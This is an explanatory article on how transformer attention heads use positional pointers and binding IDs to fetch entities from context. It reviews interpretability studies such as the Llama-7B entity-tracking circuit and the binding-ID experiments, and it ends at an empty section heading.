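# Positional pointers in attention queries: how language models fetch the right entity from context

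## Background: how one attention head tells another where to look

A positional pointer is a signal inside a language model that identifies an entry in a list by its position. For example, a prompt might put an apple in Box F, a computer in Box Q and a document in Box X, then ask what Box Q contains. To answer, the model has to bring the word "computer" from the middle of the text to the end, where it predicts the next word. In several models that researchers have studied, some components write a signal that amounts to "the second entry", and later components use it to find the second object and copy it.

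This research is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. The networks studied here are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each token separately. An attention block consists of many heads running in parallel. A positional pointer is information that one head writes and a later head uses.

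### What a head reads and writes

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of the transformer that most of this work relies on. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, and every block then adds its own output to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

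Each block only adds to the residual stream, so information stays there until a later component cancels it. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, while a single head often works in 64 or 128. The stream can therefore hold two facts at the same token without interference, and positional pointers depend on this. For example, it can store "this is the word apple" along one set of directions and "this is the first item" along another.

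A head turns the residual stream into three kinds of vector. Write x for the stream at a later token, where the head is gathering information, and y for the stream at some earlier token. The query W_Q x says what to look for, the key W_K y says what the earlier token offers, and the value W_V y is what the head will copy if it attends there. Training fixes the three matrices. The head then scores the earlier token:

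score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps scores from growing just because a head is wide. The head computes one score for its own token and one for each token before it, while a mask blocks all later tokens. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to those weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the stream at the later token. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the head in the same form, so this description is not specific to the small models of 2021.

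A head's query and key determine which positions it attends to, while its value and output matrices determine what information it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are completely separable, so one can record a head's attention weights on one run, hold them fixed, and study separately what information the head moves.

Since later heads read from a stream that earlier heads have written to, an earlier head can affect a later one by three routes.

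- In Q-composition, the earlier head writes something at the later token that enters the next head's query, and so changes where that head looks.
- In K-composition, it writes something at an earlier token that enters the key there, and so changes which queries will find that token.
- In V-composition, it changes what the later head picks up on arrival and leaves the looking alone.

V-composition is the simplest of these. Elhage and colleagues show that two heads moving information in series amount to a single "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. Q- and K-composition can't be reduced this way, because one head's output changes another head's attention pattern.

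A positional pointer acts through Q-composition, though V-composition may first have moved it to the right token. The two-layer toy model that Elhage and colleagues studied doesn't provide evidence for pointers, because the composition they found in it was K-composition. They later corrected a software bug in their measurement, and the corrected figures showed somewhat more composition but didn't change the main finding. The evidence for pointers comes from larger models.

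### Pointer, address and payload

In programming, a pointer is a variable that stores the location of data rather than the data itself, and using it to retrieve the data is called dereferencing. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) applies this vocabulary systematically to attention heads. An *address* is information at an earlier token that enters the key. A *payload* is information in the same residual stream as the address that enters the value. A *pointer* is information at a later token that enters the query. When the pointer matches the address, the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later one.

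In Prakash and colleagues' account, the pointer and the address come from one source, which the model copies to two places. The copies can differ as long as they produce a large dot product once W_Q has transformed one and W_K the other. They call this a lookback and offer a plausible intuition for why training might produce it. A model processes text from left to right, so when it reaches the word "apple" the question has not appeared yet, and preparing an answer to every possible question would be wasteful. Labelling items with addresses lets the model choose between them later. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had already used the word "pointer" for heads in GPT-2 small that share the location of a piece of information without copying the information.

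An invented example shows the arithmetic. The context has three entity groups, clauses that each tie an object to a box: the ring is in Box A, the lamp is in Box B, the rope is in Box C. The prompt ends "Box B contains the". Suppose the head that retrieves the answer has only four dimensions, so that √d is 2, and suppose the keys at the three object tokens are these:

- ring: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- lamp: (0, 1, 0, 0)
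- rope: (0, 0, 1, 0)

These are the address codes for first, second and third. They are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero, and they contain nothing about rings or lamps. At the final token, where the model predicts the answer, an earlier head has written a pointer that W_Q turns into the query (0, 8, 0, 0). The dot products with the three keys are 0, 8 and 0, and dividing by 2 gives scores of 0, 4 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, 54.6 and 1, which sum to 56.6, so the attention weights are about 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02. The head therefore retrieves almost nothing but the value vector of "lamp".

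Now change the query and leave all the keys and values alone.

| Query at the final token | Scores | Attention to ring, lamp, rope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 8, 0, 0), "second" | 0, 4, 0 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | lamp |
| (0, 0, 8, 0), "third" | 0, 0, 4 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | rope |
| (0, 4, 0, 0), "second", half as strong | 0, 2, 0 | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 | lamp, less surely |
| (0, 4, 4, 0), split between two places | 0, 2, 2 | 0.06, 0.47, 0.47 | lamp or rope |

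With the second query, the model answers "rope", although the prompt still asks about Box B. The other two rows show that a pointer can be right but weak, and softmax gives a weak pointer much less attention. Longer lists also reduce the pointer's share of attention, which would fall from 0.96 to 0.90 at full strength if there were seven groups instead of three.

In real models, the address codes overlap, several heads share the work, and some of the attention goes to tokens unrelated to the list. When a head finds no match, it often attends mostly to a default token.

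The word "positional" is easy to confuse with positional encoding, which designers add to transformers because the score formula above ignores word order. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the token embedding at the input, so the residual stream carries something like "token 14" from the start. Most current models instead use rotary encoding, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, acts on the queries and keys inside the attention block without changing the residual stream.

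Unlike a positional encoding, which designers build into the model to mark tokens, a positional pointer selects an entity group, and the model computes it from the text. In GPT-2 the distinction could be less clear, since a head might in principle copy a built-in position vector and use the copy as a pointer. Elhage and colleagues liken such vectors to token addresses. A rotary model has no such vector in its residual stream, so if the stream encodes "second", the model's layers must have computed that.

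Induction heads, the best-known heads that find things in context, also differ from heads that use positional pointers. When text repeats, they predict the next token by looking up what followed the current token last time. Elhage and colleagues found that one head copies each token's identity to the token after it. That copy enters the induction head's key by K-composition, while the query comes from the current token. So the "F" in a later "Box F" can match the token that followed an earlier "F". Because the head matches words, no earlier head has to write a position into the query.

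Prakash and colleagues distinguish lookbacks from induction heads by where the model copies information. For an induction head, the model copies information about a token only to the token right after it. In a lookback, it copies the same reference information both to the token that holds the answer and to the token where that answer will be used.

### Two kinds of prompt

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of task. In the first, the model predicts which object is in a given box. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, adapted this task from an existing dataset on entity tracking, the ability to follow which properties belong to which things through a text. One of their prompts starts "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", continues to seven boxes, and ends "Box F contains the", so the correct next token is "apple". The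 labels are random letters, each object is a single token, and nothing moves between boxes. Picking a box at random would be right one time in seven.

The object comes first in the context so that a model can't succeed just by finding the longest match with the question. In the original dataset the context read "Box F contains the apple", so the question repeated a string from it word for word.

The mask has another consequence. The "F" that labels the apple's box comes after the token "apple", so nothing in the stream at "apple" can depend on it. A head at the final token that attends directly to "apple" therefore cannot find it by its label. It has to use information already available at "apple", and the object's place in the list is an obvious candidate. A model could still avoid the problem, for instance by copying "apple" forward to the label token and fetching it from there. Experiments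 are needed to determine which method a given model uses.

The second family is attribute binding, where the model must match each entity with its own property. The simplest versions pair each of two people with one attribute. The 2025 belief stories of Prakash and colleagues require the model to link three things: a character, a container and a drink. In one story, "Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer", and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The answer to "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" is "beer". The instructions also allow "unknown", for cases where a character could not have seen what went into a container. The word order is easier for the model here because the drink comes last in its group. By the time the model processes "beer", it has already processed both Bob and the bottle, so the stream at "beer" can hold an address built from both.

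### Transplanting a pointer

Attention weights show which positions a head attended to, but not why. To find the cause, researchers change something inside the model while it runs.

The basic tool is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on an original prompt and a counterfactual prompt, copies one internal activation from the counterfactual run into the same place in the original run, and lets the computation continue. Any change in the answer comes from the information in the copied activation.

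Often only part of the vector is of interest. Writing h_o and h_c for the stream vector in the original and counterfactual runs, and P for the projection onto the directions that supposedly hold the pointer, one can replace just that part:

h_new = P h_c + (I − P) h_o

Everything outside the chosen directions stays as the original prompt left it. The hard part is choosing P. In the belief work, Prakash and colleagues trained a mask that selects directions, rewarding any selection that made the model produce the output their hypothesis predicted. They fitted each mask on 80 examples and validated it on another 80. Without the second set, the method would be nearly circular, because such a search may find directions that merely push the output toward the predicted answer. They measured success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of prompt pairs on which the altered model gives the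 predicted answer.

Path patching asks something narrower, namely whether one head matters *through a particular route*. Replacing a head's output wholesale affects everything downstream, so a large effect says little about which later component used it. Wang and colleagues designed a procedure to isolate the direct connection. With one head as the sender and, say, the query of a later head as the receiver, it goes as follows:

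1. Run the model on both prompts and store what every head writes.
2. Run the original prompt again, holding every head at its stored original output except the sender, which gets its output from the other prompt. MLPs recompute as usual. Record the query that the receiver would form under these conditions.
3. Run the original prompt a last time with nothing held fixed except the receiver, which gets the recorded query. See how far the prediction moves.

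Holding the other heads fixed in the second step removes every path that runs through them. The receiver can be a query, a key or a value, so the method can distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition, which is impossible from the attention pattern alone.

In the box task, Prakash and colleagues score each route as (p_patch − p_org) / p_org, where p_org is the probability the model normally gives the right object and p_patch is the probability after the intervention. If the probability fell from 0.60 to 0.15 (invented figures), the score would be −0.75. The most negative scores mark the routes the model depends on most. For this purpose, their second prompt is noise, with random boxes, random objects and a random question. Using noise can show that a route carries something the task needs, but not what it carries.

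For that, the second prompt needs a design. The 2024 paper by Prakash and colleagues has a compact example:

| Prompt | Entity groups, in order | The question asks about | Normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | document in X, pot in Y, cross in Z | Box X | document |
| Counterfactual | book in A, cup in B, computer in C | Box C | computer |

Suppose the experimenter copies the output of some heads from the counterfactual run into the original run. If those heads carry the object itself, the model should say "computer". If they carry the label "C", the hypothesis makes no clean prediction, because the original prompt has no Box C. A separate counterfactual tests for labels by asking about Box Y, which is missing from its own context, and there the expected answer is "pot". If the heads carry a position, in this case "third", the model should answer "cross", which is the third object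 in the original prompt but not the right answer to either prompt.

The third-answer test transplants a pointer from another prompt. The model should then output the item at the indicated place in the original prompt. The test is demanding because more mundane explanations predict other results. If the intervention had no effect, the model would still answer "document", and if it carried over the finished answer, the model would say "computer". Damage to the model's processing would more likely scatter the answers than repeatedly produce "cross". The belief stories apply the same logic to drinks. If a model would have said "coffee" and receives a pointer from a story whose answer is "tea", it should say "beer".

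The test is weaker on short lists. A belief story contains only two drinks, so an intervention that merely suppressed the original answer, "coffee", would leave "beer" as the only alternative and could look like a successful transplant. This is much less likely with seven boxes. A control that works for lists of any length is to transplant a pointer from a prompt with entirely different words whose question concerns the *same* position. The answer should then not change.

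Even if a model passes the test, "place" could mean either position in the list or token position. When both prompts follow the same template, the third object has the same token position in each, so a pointer based on list position and one based on token position will both produce "cross". Distinguishing them requires prompts in which the third object's token position differs, for instance because one prompt has extra words before the list.

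## The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B

In their 2024 work on the box task, Prakash and colleagues transplanted positions from one prompt to another in Llama-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023, and traced which heads produce the position and which use it. Llama-7B is old and small by 2026 standards, and it isn't especially good at the task. It named the right object in 66% of 500 prompts, compared with 14% for guessing. Later researchers have still reused both the search method and the resulting circuit layout.

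A circuit is a subset of a model's components that can do a task largely without the rest. Here each component is one attention head at one token, so a head that works at two tokens counts twice. Llama-7B has 1,024 heads and each prompt is 54 tokens long, which gives the 55,296 components that Prakash and colleagues cite in their conference slides. The final circuit has 72 of them, about 0.13%.

### Searching backward from the answer

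The researchers started at the output, the only place where they already knew what the information meant. They ran path patching on 300 prompts, each paired with a noise prompt, and scored every head by its direct effect on the probability of the correct object. The 50 heads with the largest effects formed the first group, and they attend mainly to the correct object in the list.

In the next round, Prakash and colleagues used those 50 heads as the receivers and found ten heads that feed them. These ten act at the final token and change the queries of the 50. In two further rounds, they found 25 heads that feed the values of the ten, then five that feed the values of the 25, bringing the total to 90. Path patching only ranks heads and gives no cutoff, so the researchers chose the sizes 50, 10, 25 and 5 themselves. They later pruned the 90 heads to 72.

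### From the box label to the object

When the model runs, information passes through the groups in the opposite order. For example, a prompt might include "The apple is in Box F" and end with "Box F contains the".

Five heads, the *Structure Readers*, act at the "F" in the list and attend mostly to other tokens in the same entity group. Their output there enters the values of the *Position Detectors*, twenty heads that act at the "F" in the question and attend back to the "F" in the list. Word identity has to matter here, because only the letter in the question distinguishes Box F from the other six boxes.

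The Detectors' output enters the values of seven *Position Transmitters*, which act at the final token, "the", and attend to the "F" in the question. The Transmitters' output then enters the queries of forty *Value Fetchers*, which also act at the final token, mostly in later layers. The Fetchers attend to "apple" and copy it into the prediction. V-composition therefore carries the pointer from the list to the question and then to the final token, where the Fetchers use it through Q-composition.

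The Fetchers therefore take the object from its own token. Llama-7B doesn't get around the word order by copying "apple" forward to the label "F". Prakash and colleagues compare this with earlier work by Lieberum and colleagues on multiple-choice questions, where the heads that write the answer attend to the letter of the correct option once the model has determined which one it is.

The researchers checked the route information takes through the model with a cruder method, attention knockout. They stopped all heads at the final token from attending to one chosen earlier token in every layer, then removed the block layer by layer and measured how accuracy recovered. The final token depends on heads in early layers that attend to the box label in the question and heads in later layers that attend to the correct object. Blocking attention to a randomly chosen token did not reduce accuracy.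 Applying the same procedure to the label in the question showed that early layers bring in essential information from the label's earlier mention. Knockout blocks every head at once, so this result doesn't depend on which 90 heads the researchers picked.

The published list of heads shows a more complicated circuit. Head 23 of layer 11 (L11H23 in the usual notation) belongs to three of the groups because it acts at all three tokens, so the list contains 67 distinct heads. More importantly, eight of the twenty Detectors are in layers 1 to 8, while the earliest Structure Readers are in layer 8. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so those eight Detectors can't read anything the Structure Readers write and must get whatever they pick up at the earlier "F" from somewhere else.

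The circuit also has no heads at the object tokens, so it shows how the model builds the pointer but not how "apple" gets the address that the pointer matches.

### Testing what the heads carry

Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking to identify what travels along these routes. In this method, a desideratum is a set of prompt pairs, each with a target answer. If the right components are given their activations from the second prompt while the model runs on the first, the model should output the target. An optimiser searches for components that produce this result.

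*Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, using arithmetic prompts in LLaMA-13B, a larger version of Llama-7B. The prompts assign numbers to variables and ask for a result. The aim was to find the components that fetch a variable's value, as distinct from those that compute or write the result.

Suppose x is 52, y is 30 and the task is to compute x + y (the numbers are invented). The test for the first desideratum, value dependence, patches in activations from a prompt where x is 13, and the answer should change from 82 to 43. Components that hold the finished sum would also pass this test. The test for the second desideratum, operation invariance, rules them out by patching in activations from a prompt where x and y are the same but the task is to compute x − y. Components that only fetch x should leave the answer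 at 82, while those that hold the result would change it to 22.

To search for the components, the method gives each one a weight w between 0 and 1 and mixes its two outputs:

mixed output = w · (output on the first prompt) + (1 − w) · (output on the second prompt)

A weight of 1 leaves the component unchanged and a weight of 0 replaces it completely. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, with a penalty for replacing many components, and rounding at the end sets each weight to 0 or 1. Adjusting the weights together lets the method find components that only have an effect in combination, which testing heads one at a time would miss.

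Davies and colleagues trained a mask on two tests, value dependence and operation invariance, which selected nine heads and one MLP out of 1,640 heads and MLPs. On held-out problems, judged by the first digit of the answer, these ten components passed the value dependence test 84% of the time and the operation invariance test 82% of the time. A mask trained only on value dependence scored 93% on that test but 11% on operation invariance. It selected ten MLPs, mostly in late layers, which probably write the finished result. The mask trained on both tests also worked on multiplication, which was not in the training problems, with scores of 84% and 91%.

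So the method is only as good as its targets. If two explanations predict the same target, the mask may settle on the wrong one. In the box task the targets had to separate the object, the box label and the position. In the example from the previous section, the first prompt lists a document, a pot and a cross in Boxes X, Y and Z and asks about Box X. The second lists a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C, and its question varies:

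| The second prompt asks about | If the heads carry the object | If they carry the label | If they carry the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box B | **cup** | no clear prediction | pot |
| Box Y, which is not in its list | no clear prediction | **pot** | no clear prediction |
| Box C | computer | no clear prediction | **cross** |

The bold entries are the targets Prakash and colleagues used. The label and position tests are the ones described earlier. The object test should make the model output "cup", a word that doesn't appear in the first prompt.

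The label test is the least convincing of these because the question in the second prompt names a box that doesn't appear earlier in the prompt. The Detectors have no earlier "Y" to attend to, so their output may be unusual. If patching fails to produce "pot", the odd prompt could be the reason.

The researchers trained a separate mask for each test within each group, using 1,000 prompt pairs. The object mask selected all 40 Value Fetchers. The position mask selected 5 of the 7 Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Detectors. They then patched the selected heads on 500 new examples and repeated this ten times with fresh samples. Patching the Fetchers mainly transferred the object, while patching the Transmitters or the Detectors mainly transferred the position. The Structure Readers responded to none of the tests.

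Unlike Davies and colleagues, they trained each mask on a single desideratum, with no invariance test to rule out rival explanations. Rival explanations are less of a concern here because heads that hold a finished answer can't produce "cross". The pointer's effect was far from total, though. In follow-up tests with altered wording, patching the Transmitters produced the answer predicted by position at most 38% of the time.

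### Can the circuit replace the model?

To test whether the heads they had found were enough, Prakash and colleagues adapted three measures from Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2: minimality, faithfulness and completeness. All three use mean ablation. The researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output, which removes information specific to the current prompt, but did not ablate any MLPs. They then measured accuracy over 500 prompts.

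Minimality asks whether each head earns its place. Removing one head at a time is misleading when several do the same job, because the others cover for it. So for each head v, the researchers also removed a set K of up to 30% of the other heads in its group, chosen by how much v matters once they are gone. They then computed

contribution of v = (accuracy without K − accuracy without K and v) / accuracy without K and v

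Suppose the circuit's accuracy is 0.500 with K removed and 0.480 with both K and v removed. The contribution of v is then 0.020 / 0.480, or 4.2%, so v stays in the circuit. If accuracy fell only to 0.497, the contribution would be 0.6%, below the 1% cutoff, and v would be removed. This step removed ten Fetchers, three Transmitters and five Detectors.

Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. Both were 0.66, so the score was 1.00. Ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each token averaged 0.00. Random circuits are an easy baseline to beat because they damage the model so much that it does worse than naming listed objects at random, which would give 14% accuracy.

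The perfect score is also weaker than it sounds. It compares averages, so the circuit and the full model could be right on different prompts. Pruning also kept only heads that help, while the full model contains some that seem to interfere. A larger circuit of 175 heads, found in a fine-tuned version of the model, scores 0.77 when run in Llama-7B itself, compared with 0.66 for the full model. The 72-head circuit may therefore match the full model's score because it leaves out both useful and harmful heads, whose effects happen to cancel.

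Mean ablation might also explain how the circuit can work with no heads at the object tokens. All the prompts share one template, so averaging a head's output separately at each token position would preserve whatever third objects have in common. That could include the address "third", in which case the ablation itself would supply part of the mechanism.

Completeness tests whether removing heads affects the circuit in the same way as the full model. The researchers removed the same heads from both and compared their accuracies. A large gap means the full model has other components that can perform the task.

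| Heads removed | Full model | Circuit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Position Detectors | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Position Transmitters | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Value Fetchers | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Random parts of the circuit | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Neither the circuit nor the model can do the task without the Detectors, so they are the best-supported part of the account. Without the Transmitters or the Fetchers, the circuit fails almost completely, but the model still gets about a fifth of the prompts right. Other heads must therefore be able to move some of the position information and fetch some of the objects. They might do this all the time, or they might be backup heads like those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, which become active only when the usual heads are missing. Prakash and colleagues leave both possibilities open and accept that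 the circuit is incomplete.

Removing the Structure Readers lowers the full model's accuracy by only 8 percentage points. This fits the layer numbers, since many Detectors are in layers where they can't depend on the Structure Readers.

### How firm the head labels are

The name "Structure Reader" is based only on the heads' attention patterns. Path patching showed that these heads have some effect on the Detectors, but no test revealed what information the Structure Readers carry, and Prakash and colleagues call their functionality a mystery in their slides.

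The Structure Readers come at the start of the chain, where one would hope to see the model work out the position. None of the heads in the circuit has a known role in counting entity groups. The MLPs might do it, but the researchers included every MLP in the circuit without analysing any of them. The analysis therefore shows that the model moves a position around, but not where the position comes from.

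Even the simplest label, "Value Fetcher", has turned out to be imprecise. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an AI model, Claude Opus 4.1, runs experiments on the heads of a known circuit and describes what each one does. They compared its descriptions with the published labels for six circuits, including this one. Four of the five people who wrote the 2024 paper took part. The system's descriptions of several Value Fetchers differed from the label, so the researchers tested all 40 heads on 500 examples.

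Only 12 of the 40 Fetcher heads attend most to the right object in more than half of the examples. Ten of those 12 are in layers 15 to 18, and the other two are among the 23 Fetchers from layer 19 upward. The researchers also used the logit lens, which reads each head's output as if it were the model's final output. For five heads, all in layer 21 or later, the top word was a wrong object from the list more than half the time. The head that least fits the Fetcher label is L24H5, which attends most to the right object in 17% of examples and has a wrong object as its top word in 66%.

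Some of this could reflect the model's own errors, since Llama-7B gets a third of the prompts wrong, but that can't explain figures as low as 17%, or L14H13, which attends most to the right object in only 2% of examples. A further test gave the label more support. Haklay and colleagues replaced each head's output with one from another prompt and counted how often the right object became more likely by at least 1%. No head exceeded 18%, so few of them regularly make the right object less likely.

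The object mask could include all 40 heads because its training penalty was small. Replacing a head added 0.01 to the loss, so a head was worth including if it raised the target's logit (its score before the softmax) by more than 0.01. Selection therefore shows only that a head helps a little when the whole group acts together, and the head may not fetch the right object by itself. The same caution applies to the 5 Transmitters and 14 Detectors in the position masks, although nobody has published a comparable head-by-head check of those.

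Haklay and colleagues also tested the grouping as a whole. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They used the size of this change as the distance between two heads and calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are closer to their own group than to any other. The four published groups scored 0.17 and random groupings scored −0.24. The groups capture a real difference between heads, but they are not sharply separated.

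An AI agent that reproduced the published labels would provide only weak evidence for them, because it could have guessed them without running experiments. When Claude Opus 4.1 was asked about the circuit without any experimental results, it replied that it had no specific knowledge of it. It still guessed a procedure broadly like the published one from a single example prompt.

Replication in other models is better evidence. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, ran the same kind of search on four newer models from the Gemma and Llama families. In their harder task, the model must name the object in one of three boxes after two of the boxes swap contents. They used the 2024 circuit to guide their interpretation but selected the heads afresh. In Gemma 2 9B, they again found heads that change the queries of the heads that fetch the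 object. A circuit of 38 of the model's 672 heads had an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model. Random sets of heads scored 0.34, which is about chance, because this measure only compares the three listed objects with each other.

Oh and Demberg's study has some of the same weaknesses. They also fixed the group sizes in advance, at 50, 50, 25, 10 and 10. As with the Structure Readers, the last group in their search was the least secure, and in Gemma 2 9B pruning removed every head in it.

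They also tested for a pointer more directly by transplanting only attention patterns. Their example prompt puts the rabbit in Box R and the sock in Box S, then swaps the contents, so Box R ends up with the sock, the second object in the list. They took the attention patterns of the heads that feed the object fetchers from another prompt, whose answer was the first object in its list, an egg. The logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, rose by 6.79. In a control where the other prompt differed only in its objects, the logit of "egg" rose by 0.26. So the patterns carry a location, not a word. This result is harder to interpret than the one from Llama-7B because Box R held the rabbit before the swap, so an intervention that made the model ignore the swap would also have raised the logit of "rabbit".

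## What the pointer encodes: token position, order of mention or an abstract tag

In Llama-7B, a pointer to the third object in one prompt made the model name the third object in another. Both prompts followed the same template, so the pointer could encode a token position, such as "token 16", or an order of mention, such as the third entity group in the list. It could also encode an arbitrary tag shared by the members of a group, which only has to differ from the other tags in the prompt.

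These candidates make different predictions once an experimenter inserts text or moves activations.

| Intervention | Token position | Order of mention | Arbitrary tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant a pointer from a prompt with filler words before its list | Lands too late in the list | Lands on the same place in the list | No fixed prediction |
| Transplant a pointer from a prompt with an extra group at the start | Lands one group later | Lands one group later | No fixed prediction |
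| Make two entities' activations trade token positions | Answers swap | Answers stay, if the activations already hold the order | Answers stay |
| Swap only the tags inside the activations | No effect | Answers swap, if the tag encodes the order | Answers swap |

The order-of-mention and abstract-tag accounts can both be true. A model might assign tags in order of mention and later check only whether two tags match, without using the order. Most of the evidence fits this combination, though no single study shows both parts.

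### Tags that move with the activations

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) argue for abstract tags, based mostly on experiments with LLaMA-30B. One of their prompts places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The people are the entities and the countries are their attributes. When asked for Bob's city, the model should answer "Bangkok".

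Their hypothesis is that the model gives the k-th entity and the k-th attribute the same *binding ID*, an abstract tag that doesn't depend on the words. Two binding functions describe the result:

activations at the entity = Γ_E(e, k)

activations at the attribute = Γ_A(a, k)

Here e is the person, a is the country and k is the ID. According to the hypothesis, nothing else in those activations affects the answer. The model finds the country whose ID matches that of the person in the question.

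The first prediction is *factorizability*, meaning that one can replace an entity or an attribute by replacing the activations at its own token. Suppose another prompt begins by placing Carol in the capital of Italy. The experimenter copies the activations at "Italy", from every layer, over those at "France", and holds the activations at later context tokens fixed so that the change can't spread through them. The model should now favour "Rome" when asked about Alice, and its answer about Bob should stay the same. Feng and Steinhardt found this pattern. When they transplanted a person and a country together, the model matched the new person to the new country, and when asked about the old person, it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the candidates.

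In this experiment the name comes before the country, so the model could have written "Alice" into the activations at "France". It can't do the same in the box task, where the label comes after the object. If the model had relied on the stored name here, the transplanted activations for "Italy" would have carried "Carol", and the model would not have answered "Italy" when asked about Alice. Whatever ties person to country must therefore be something the two prompts share, such as being mentioned first.

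The second prediction is *position independence*. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys according to token position, so the score depends on

(R_m W_Q x) · (R_n W_K y)

where R_m and R_n are the rotations for tokens m and n. By changing R_n, an experimenter can make an earlier token appear to be somewhere else without altering its stream. Feng and Steinhardt slid the two people's activations past each other until they had traded places, and then did the same with the countries. If the model matched people to countries by token position, a full trade would have reversed its answers.

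Moving the people made almost no difference. Moving the countries slightly raised the probability of whichever country came later, regardless of who the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias, which probably arises because rotary encoding favours nearby tokens. Their accuracy measure corrects for this bias by subtracting each candidate's median log-probability.

"Position independence" is compatible with a "positional" pointer because the two phrases use "position" differently. Feng and Steinhardt changed where the activations appeared to be when later heads looked for them, but didn't change what earlier layers had already written there. If the streams at "Alice" and "France" both contain "first", that information moves with them. The experiment therefore rules out matching by current token position, but leaves order of mention as a possible source of the tag. Feng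 and Steinhardt themselves number the IDs by order of mention.

The experiment also doesn't rule out that earlier layers may have recorded the token position itself in the stream, in which case that record would have moved too. Only tests with inserted text can exclude this.

In pointer terms, the attribute's binding ID is an address. To use the entity's ID as a pointer, the model would have to pick it up at the question and carry it to the final token. Feng and Steinhardt intervened only on the context and didn't trace the ID into any head's query.

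### Swapping the tags

To change the tags without changing the words, Feng and Steinhardt assumed that the model simply adds the two together:

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

with a similar equation for entities. The tag vector b_A(k) isn't observable on its own, but the difference between two tags is. They averaged the activations at second attributes over 500 samples and subtracted the average at first attributes. The countries average out, which leaves

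Δ_A = b_A(2) − b_A(1)

Adding Δ_A at the first country and subtracting it at the second should swap the two tags, and so should swap the model's answers. The table gives accuracy against the original text, so a complete swap scores 0.

| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the attributes' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
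| Swap the entities' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Swap both, using random vectors of the same length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is the most convincing. Two interventions that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to cancel out, whereas two swaps should.

With only two people, there is only one wrong answer to switch to, so Feng and Steinhardt also used three people and rotated the tags, giving the first person the second's tag and so on. On most tasks the answers followed the rotation, more reliably in larger models from two unrelated families, LLaMA and Pythia.

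The altered tags also affected later reasoning. In a harder task, LLaMA-65B had to work out a person's city from their country and then look up which colour the person in that city likes. Accuracy was 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people, fell to between 0.24 and 0.28 when the researchers swapped one set of tags, and returned to 0.71 and 0.77 when they swapped both sets.

Tags from one task often work in another. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt erased the differences between the tags, then added differences measured on the same task or on others. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own differences and 0.87 with those from a format that names all the people before any of the countries, so a person and a country can share a tag without appearing in the same sentence. Differences from prompts about favourite foods gave 0.80, coloured shapes 0.71 and short biographies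 0.47. Adding nothing or a random vector gave about 0.30, roughly chance.

The distance between tags also matters. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between two tags and then moved each tag to a chosen point on a plane. When the two points were close together, accuracy was near 50%, which is chance when choosing between two people. When they were far apart, accuracy was high, even at points well outside the area between the model's own tags. Random vectors don't work as tags.

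So the tags don't have to mean "first" and "second" for the model to retrieve an answer. Any two points on the plane work if they are far enough apart, as one would expect if the model only checks whether tags match. The confusion between close tags also fits how a head scores tokens, since similar keys have similar dot products with the same query. This confusion would be worst in a list with many groups.

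Models also use solutions other than binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B, an instruction-tuned model, two lettered options followed by a film review to classify. In one prompt C stood for "Negative" and A for "Positive", and in another the letters were swapped. They copied the activations at "ative", the end of "Negative", and at the whitespace after it from one prompt into the other. The text and its place in the list were the same in both prompts, so copying a binding ID would have made no difference, yet the model's answer changed almost completely. The model had apparently stored the option's letter in those activations, which Feng and Steinhardt call *direct binding*.

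### A tag in a network without attention

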